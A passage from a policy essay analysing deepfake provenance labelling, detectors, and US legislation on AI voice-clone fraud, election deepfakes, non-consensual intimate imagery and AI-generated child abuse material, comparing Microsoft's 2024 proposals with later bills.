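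The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's upcoming duty on platforms is the more important addition to Smith's proposals because it addresses the routine removal of provenance data as well as deliberate deception.

Young and colleagues make two serious criticisms of the California law. It requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but novices can already remove visible marks and sophisticated attackers can remove invisible ones. The duty it places on platforms may also cover older kinds of metadata that have no cryptographic signature, so anyone can edit them, for instance to make an old photograph of a disaster look as if it was taken today. A platform that displayed such data next to secure credentials could make the false date more convincing.

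### Fakes that nobody labels

An obvious objection to labelling is that people who make malicious deepfakes won't label them. They can use open-source models that add no credentials, or remove the credentials afterwards. Smith accepted much of this in his Microsoft post on the accord. He expected determined attackers, especially well-funded governments, to build their own tools, and wanted companies to work together to detect the resulting deepfakes.

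Detectors look for signs of AI in the file itself, so they don't need the creator's cooperation. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult tests. Attackers can also adapt their fakes to a particular detector. A missed fake does more harm when people have more trust in the detector.

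Smith's white paper proposes signing authentic media first, which is a better approach because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the person making the fake. If a campaign signs all its official videos, voters have a reason to doubt an unsigned one presented as the campaign's. Microsoft wanted the US government to set an example by signing its own photographs and recordings sooner than planned.

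Labelling works best when the fake imitates an official source. The recording of Michal Šimečka before Slovakia's election was supposed to be a leaked private conversation, which nobody would expect him to have signed, so signing every campaign speech would have done little to disprove it. Signing also would not have helped the voters who heard the fake Biden on the phone. Microsoft proposed that the government explore standards for future phones that could display provenance information for calls in real time.

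Signing authentic media could also make people too suspicious of unsigned media. Recent phones and cameras, such as Google's Pixel 10 and Nikon's Z6 III, can add credentials, but many people will keep using older devices for years. Young and colleagues warn that viewers may come to distrust unsigned footage, including genuine recordings that witnesses without signing tools made of human rights abuses.

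## The deepfake fraud law and other laws Smith asked for

Labels do little to stop a scammer, so Smith also wanted changes to criminal law. In the post that launched the white paper, he called a deepfake fraud statute one of the most important things the United States could do. Congress had not passed one by December 2026, although it had passed a law on intimate imagery, another of his priorities.

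### The 2024 proposal

In the white paper, Microsoft accepted that Congress could revise existing fraud laws to deal with synthetic content, but it preferred a new statute modelled on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010. That law covers spoofing, in which a caller makes a false name or number appear on someone else's phone. Spoofing is often harmless, as when a doctor calls from her own mobile and shows the clinic's number. It is an offence when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

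Smith's white paper applied the same test to AI. The offence would be "the knowing transmission of synthetic content" with any of those three intentions. A studio could clone an actor's voice for a film, but a scammer could not use the clone to ask the actor's mother for money. Guilt would depend on the sender's intent, so Congress would not have to decide which AI content is acceptable.

Microsoft also borrowed the Caller ID Act's mix of enforcers. The Justice Department would prosecute, and either the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would bring civil cases. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal law, though federal agencies would have a right to intervene. Courts could seize property and order offenders to stop.

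Microsoft's suggested wording was very broad. Synthetic content includes text, so a fraudulent email written with a chatbot would count. The wording did not require the AI content itself to deceive anyone, so it might cover a swindler who used an AI picture of a beach in a fraudulent brochure. "Cause harm" could also cover political attacks unrelated to theft. Microsoft offered the wording only as an example and called the Caller ID Act an imperfect template, but Congress would have had to narrow the wording.

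### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

On 4 March 2026, Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version as S. 3982, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*. Representatives Vern Buchanan and Darren Soto introduced the House companion, H.R. 7786, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026). Smith's known contribution is an endorsement saying Microsoft would "strongly support" the bill, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026). AARP, the National Consumers League and the Bank Policy Institute also backed it.

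| | Microsoft's proposal, 2024 | Senate bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly transmitting the content | Falsely posing as a real or imaginary person, in a way meant to seem genuine |
| Content | Any synthetic content | Audio or visual depictions of a person that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing |
| Intent | To defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value | To defraud someone of money, a document or another thing of value |
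| Criminal penalty | Prison and fines, with no amounts given | Up to three years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Forfeiture | Civil seizure and forfeiture | Proceeds of the crime and personal property used to commit it |
| Civil enforcement | FCC or FTC, and state attorneys general | FTC |
| Offenders abroad | No specific rule | Explicit US jurisdiction |

The bill calls the fake depiction a digital impersonation. It would cover impersonations made with any software, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the software used AI. But it would not cover a fraudulent email unless the email came with a fake recording or picture of a person. It also would not cover a doctored government document, which Smith's foreword to the white paper lists among the dangers of AI.

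Covering imaginary people is useful because many scammers invent someone instead of copying a real person. A romance scammer may use AI-generated photographs of a woman who doesn't exist, and a seller of worthless supplements may invent a doctor to recommend them. The bill would apply to both if the fake looked real enough and the scammer meant to defraud.

The realism test is harder to justify. It depends on whether a reasonable person could tell the fake from the real thing, even if the victim could not. A scammer who takes an elderly man's savings with a clumsy deepfake could argue that most people would have noticed. The test makes more sense in a law about free expression, where it protects obvious jokes, but someone who intends to steal money doesn't need that protection.

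### A grandchild's voice and $9,000

Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice from an online video and, while the man is at work, uses it to call his grandmother in Ohio from another state. She hears what sounds like her grandson, crying and telling her that the police have arrested him and he needs $9,000 for bail. A man claiming to be his lawyer then gives her bank account details, and she sends the money.

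In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026) told the Senate Aging Committee about a Pennsylvania attorney who nearly lost $9,000 in February 2020 after hearing what he later believed was a clone of his son's voice. He was about to wire the money to a supposed lawyer for bail when his real son called.

Federal wire fraud law already covers the Ohio call. A prosecutor has to prove that the scammer intended to get money through a deceptive scheme, told a lie that mattered to the scheme, and used an interstate or international wire communication to carry it out. The lie here is that the caller is her grandson, and the phone call is the wire communication. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. The crime is the same however the scammer produced the voice, even by mimicry.

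Under the Senate bill, the prosecutor would also have to prove that software made the voice and that a reasonable person could not have told it from the grandson's. Few people record such calls, so unless investigators found the audio on the scammer's computer, the main evidence of its quality might be what a frightened woman remembered. The man who played the lawyer used his own voice, so he could be charged under the bill only as an accomplice, whereas wire fraud law covers him directly. The maximum sentence under the bill would be three years.

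The obvious objection is that the new crime would be harder to prove than wire fraud and carry a lighter maximum sentence. Ferraro, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, cites the adage "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI". The bill also wouldn't close a gap for failed scams, because wire fraud law already covers a scammer whose victim hangs up without paying.

The difference in maximum sentences matters less than it seems in the Ohio case, because federal sentencing guidelines tie punishment for fraud largely to the amount lost. A first offender who stole $9,000 from one person would usually get far less than three years under either law. The difference would matter a great deal in a case like the $25 million Hong Kong fraud, where an American prosecutor would surely prefer the wire fraud charge.

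Supporters reply that existing laws are out of date. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in a release from the Office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, pointed out that Congress wrote them before anyone with a laptop could clone a voice in minutes. But wire fraud law is broad enough to apply whatever technique the scammer uses. Supporters would have a stronger case if they could cite a deepfake scam that prosecutors had been unable to charge. A separate offence might still help by making deepfake scams easier to count and giving police a reason to prioritise them.

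The case for new civil powers is stronger. An FTC rule has banned impersonating businesses and government bodies since April 2024. Ferraro testified in July 2026 that the agency had proposed extending the rule to ban impersonating individuals, such as the grandson in Ohio. The bill would treat a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties and refunds for victims.

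The Senate bill would give state attorneys general no new powers, although Smith's foreword specifically asked for them to have a legal framework for these cases. The omission is significant because they already deal with this kind of scam. In April 2025, for example, the attorney general of Washington, DC warned residents about callers who used AI to imitate relatives and demand money. States could still use their own fraud laws, because the bill has no general clause overriding them.

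The caller may also be abroad. The bill would let American courts hear such a case, but another country would still have to find and hand over the suspect. The bill therefore directs the FTC to identify the ten countries where the most such frauds originate and lets the agency seek cooperation agreements with them. The attorney general would review existing agreements with foreign police. These measures might do more for victims than the new offence, and Congress could adopt them without it.

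### Rival bills and the state of play

Congress could increase the penalties for existing crimes when the offender uses AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, would raise maximum fines for mail, wire and bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million. It would set maximum prison terms for AI-assisted offences at 20 to 30 years, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). This would avoid the weak three-year maximum, but it would not give the FTC the new power over individual impersonation.

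The Great American AI Act, a much broader proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would double fines for the same four crimes when AI is involved, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. It would also override state laws regulating AI models for three years. Smith's white paper had suggested a more modest way to increase punishment, in which the US Sentencing Commission would tell judges to treat synthetic content as an aggravating factor.

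The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, is closer to Smith's idea. It would ban using AI to impersonate any person with intent to defraud. It would also require people who use AI to emulate a human in calls or texts to disclose that they are using AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

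No committee appears to have voted on the AI Fraud Accountability Act by December 2026. The Senate had referred it to the Commerce Committee, and the House had referred it to four committees. The law firm Steptoe still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August, but that label doesn't rule out a committee vote. Steptoe also used it for the NO FAKES Act, a bill on people's rights over their likenesses that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). But Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 3982* (2026) also lists the March referral as the Senate bill's latest action.

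Congress has made more progress on helping investigators. In May 2026 the House Financial Services Committee approved several fraud measures, including one for a federal strategy on AI-powered financial fraud (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud*, 2026). In September the House passed a bill to let local police spend federal grants on fraud investigations. In November it was unclear whether the Senate would act on it before the end of the year (Schoeff, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

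### The scammer or the toolmaker

The AI Fraud Accountability Act targets the person who commits the fraud. A company that sells voice cloning would not be guilty just because a customer used its product to steal, since the company had no intent to defraud. An executive who knowingly helped the scammer could still face charges as an accomplice.

The bill also extends an existing defence in the Communications Act to the new crime. The defence protects anyone who only provides access or a connection to a network they don't control, including the transmission and temporary storage this involves. In the Ohio case, it would protect a company that only connected the scammer to someone else's network. It probably wouldn't protect the voice-cloning company, because it doesn't cover creating the content, so that company would have to rely on its lack of intent. Anyone who conspires with the scammer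 can't use the defence either.

Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, argues in *The AI Deception Machine* that AI companies deploy powerful tools with little regard for foreseeable harm. Winters also criticises the FTC for setting aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. The FTC had originally treated supplying such a tool as unlawful in itself. Its reversal makes the agency less likely to pursue the maker of a voice-cloning tool that scammers used.

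Congress could require companies that make voice-cloning tools to use reasonable safeguards, such as checking that a customer has permission to clone a voice, and make them liable only if they failed to do so. There are good reasons not to hold them responsible for every crime, since voice cloning helps people who have lost their speech and a company can't know what each customer intends. Smith's white paper supported a similar compromise for sexual deepfakes, endorsing a bill that would hold AI services accountable but protect those that made good-faith efforts to prevent abuse. Microsoft, which sells synthetic voices and would have been subject to such a rule for fraud, did not propose one.

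Existing law gives companies that make AI tools some recourse against people who misuse them. In December 2024, Microsoft used computer fraud, copyright and racketeering laws to sue people it accused of misusing its AI services to create harmful images.

### Election deepfakes

For elections, Microsoft endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would ban distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or images of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It has exceptions for satire and news coverage. Its sponsors reintroduced it after the 2024 election, but Steptoe still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026.

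Microsoft also urged the Federal Election Commission to apply its existing rule against fraudulent misrepresentation to AI ads. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule but said the existing one applied whatever technology a campaign used. That rule mainly covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would write a broader ban into law. About 30 states already had similar laws, according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

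Some of those state laws may not survive in court. California banned materially deceptive election content in 2024, and the maker of a parody video that cloned Kamala Harris's voice sued over the ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck it down as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

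The first ruling is a problem for Smith's advice to the states, because the white paper had recommended the phrase "materially deceptive" along with exceptions for free speech. California used that phrase but required parodies to carry a prominent label. The federal bill exempts satire without requiring a label, which should make it easier to defend. Courts would still have to decide whether an ad like the one showing Senator Ossoff at a beauty treatment was satire. The fraud bill is easier to defend because the Constitution doesn't protect lies told to steal money.

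### Intimate imagery

Congress acted most decisively on non-consensual intimate imagery. Smith's white paper endorsed two bills, one on sharing real images and another on sharing digitally altered ones. Neither became law in 2024, but the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both kinds of image. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate without opposition, according to Legis1, a service that reports on Congress. The white paper did not inspire the act, because Senator Ted Cruz introduced the first version in June 2024, before the paper was published.

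The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. This is close to what Microsoft wanted, since it had argued that victims should not have to prove an intent to cause distress. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged two men with publishing AI-generated pornography of people without their consent. Legis1 describes these as among the first major prosecutions under the law.

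Microsoft had also wanted laws against creating these images. The Take It Down Act punishes publication and certain threats to publish, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer. Victims also can't sue for damages under the act. The DEFIANCE Act would let them sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not passed the House by August.

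### Child sexual abuse material

Federal law already covered much AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2024, as the FBI had said, so Microsoft concentrated on the states. It praised new laws in South Dakota and Washington and a pending bill in California, which became law in September 2024. In Congress, a bill specifically banning AI-produced child pornography was still at the "Introduced" stage in August 2026, according to Steptoe.

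Free speech protections limit the law here too. The white paper describes the first federal charges over images made entirely with AI, against a Wisconsin man accused of generating thousands of them and sending some to a boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home, on constitutional grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

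Microsoft's most unusual request was for Congress to give companies a clear legal basis for testing whether AI models can generate abuse material. A company may have to try to make a model produce such material, and a successful test could create an illegal image. The white paper also asked Congress to let companies train detection software on abuse images they had lawfully kept.

Congress does not appear to have done either. The Take It Down Act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's August 2026 tracker, though the tracker is selective. The British government had already proposed, in November 2025, letting authorised AI developers and child-safety groups test whether models can produce such images.
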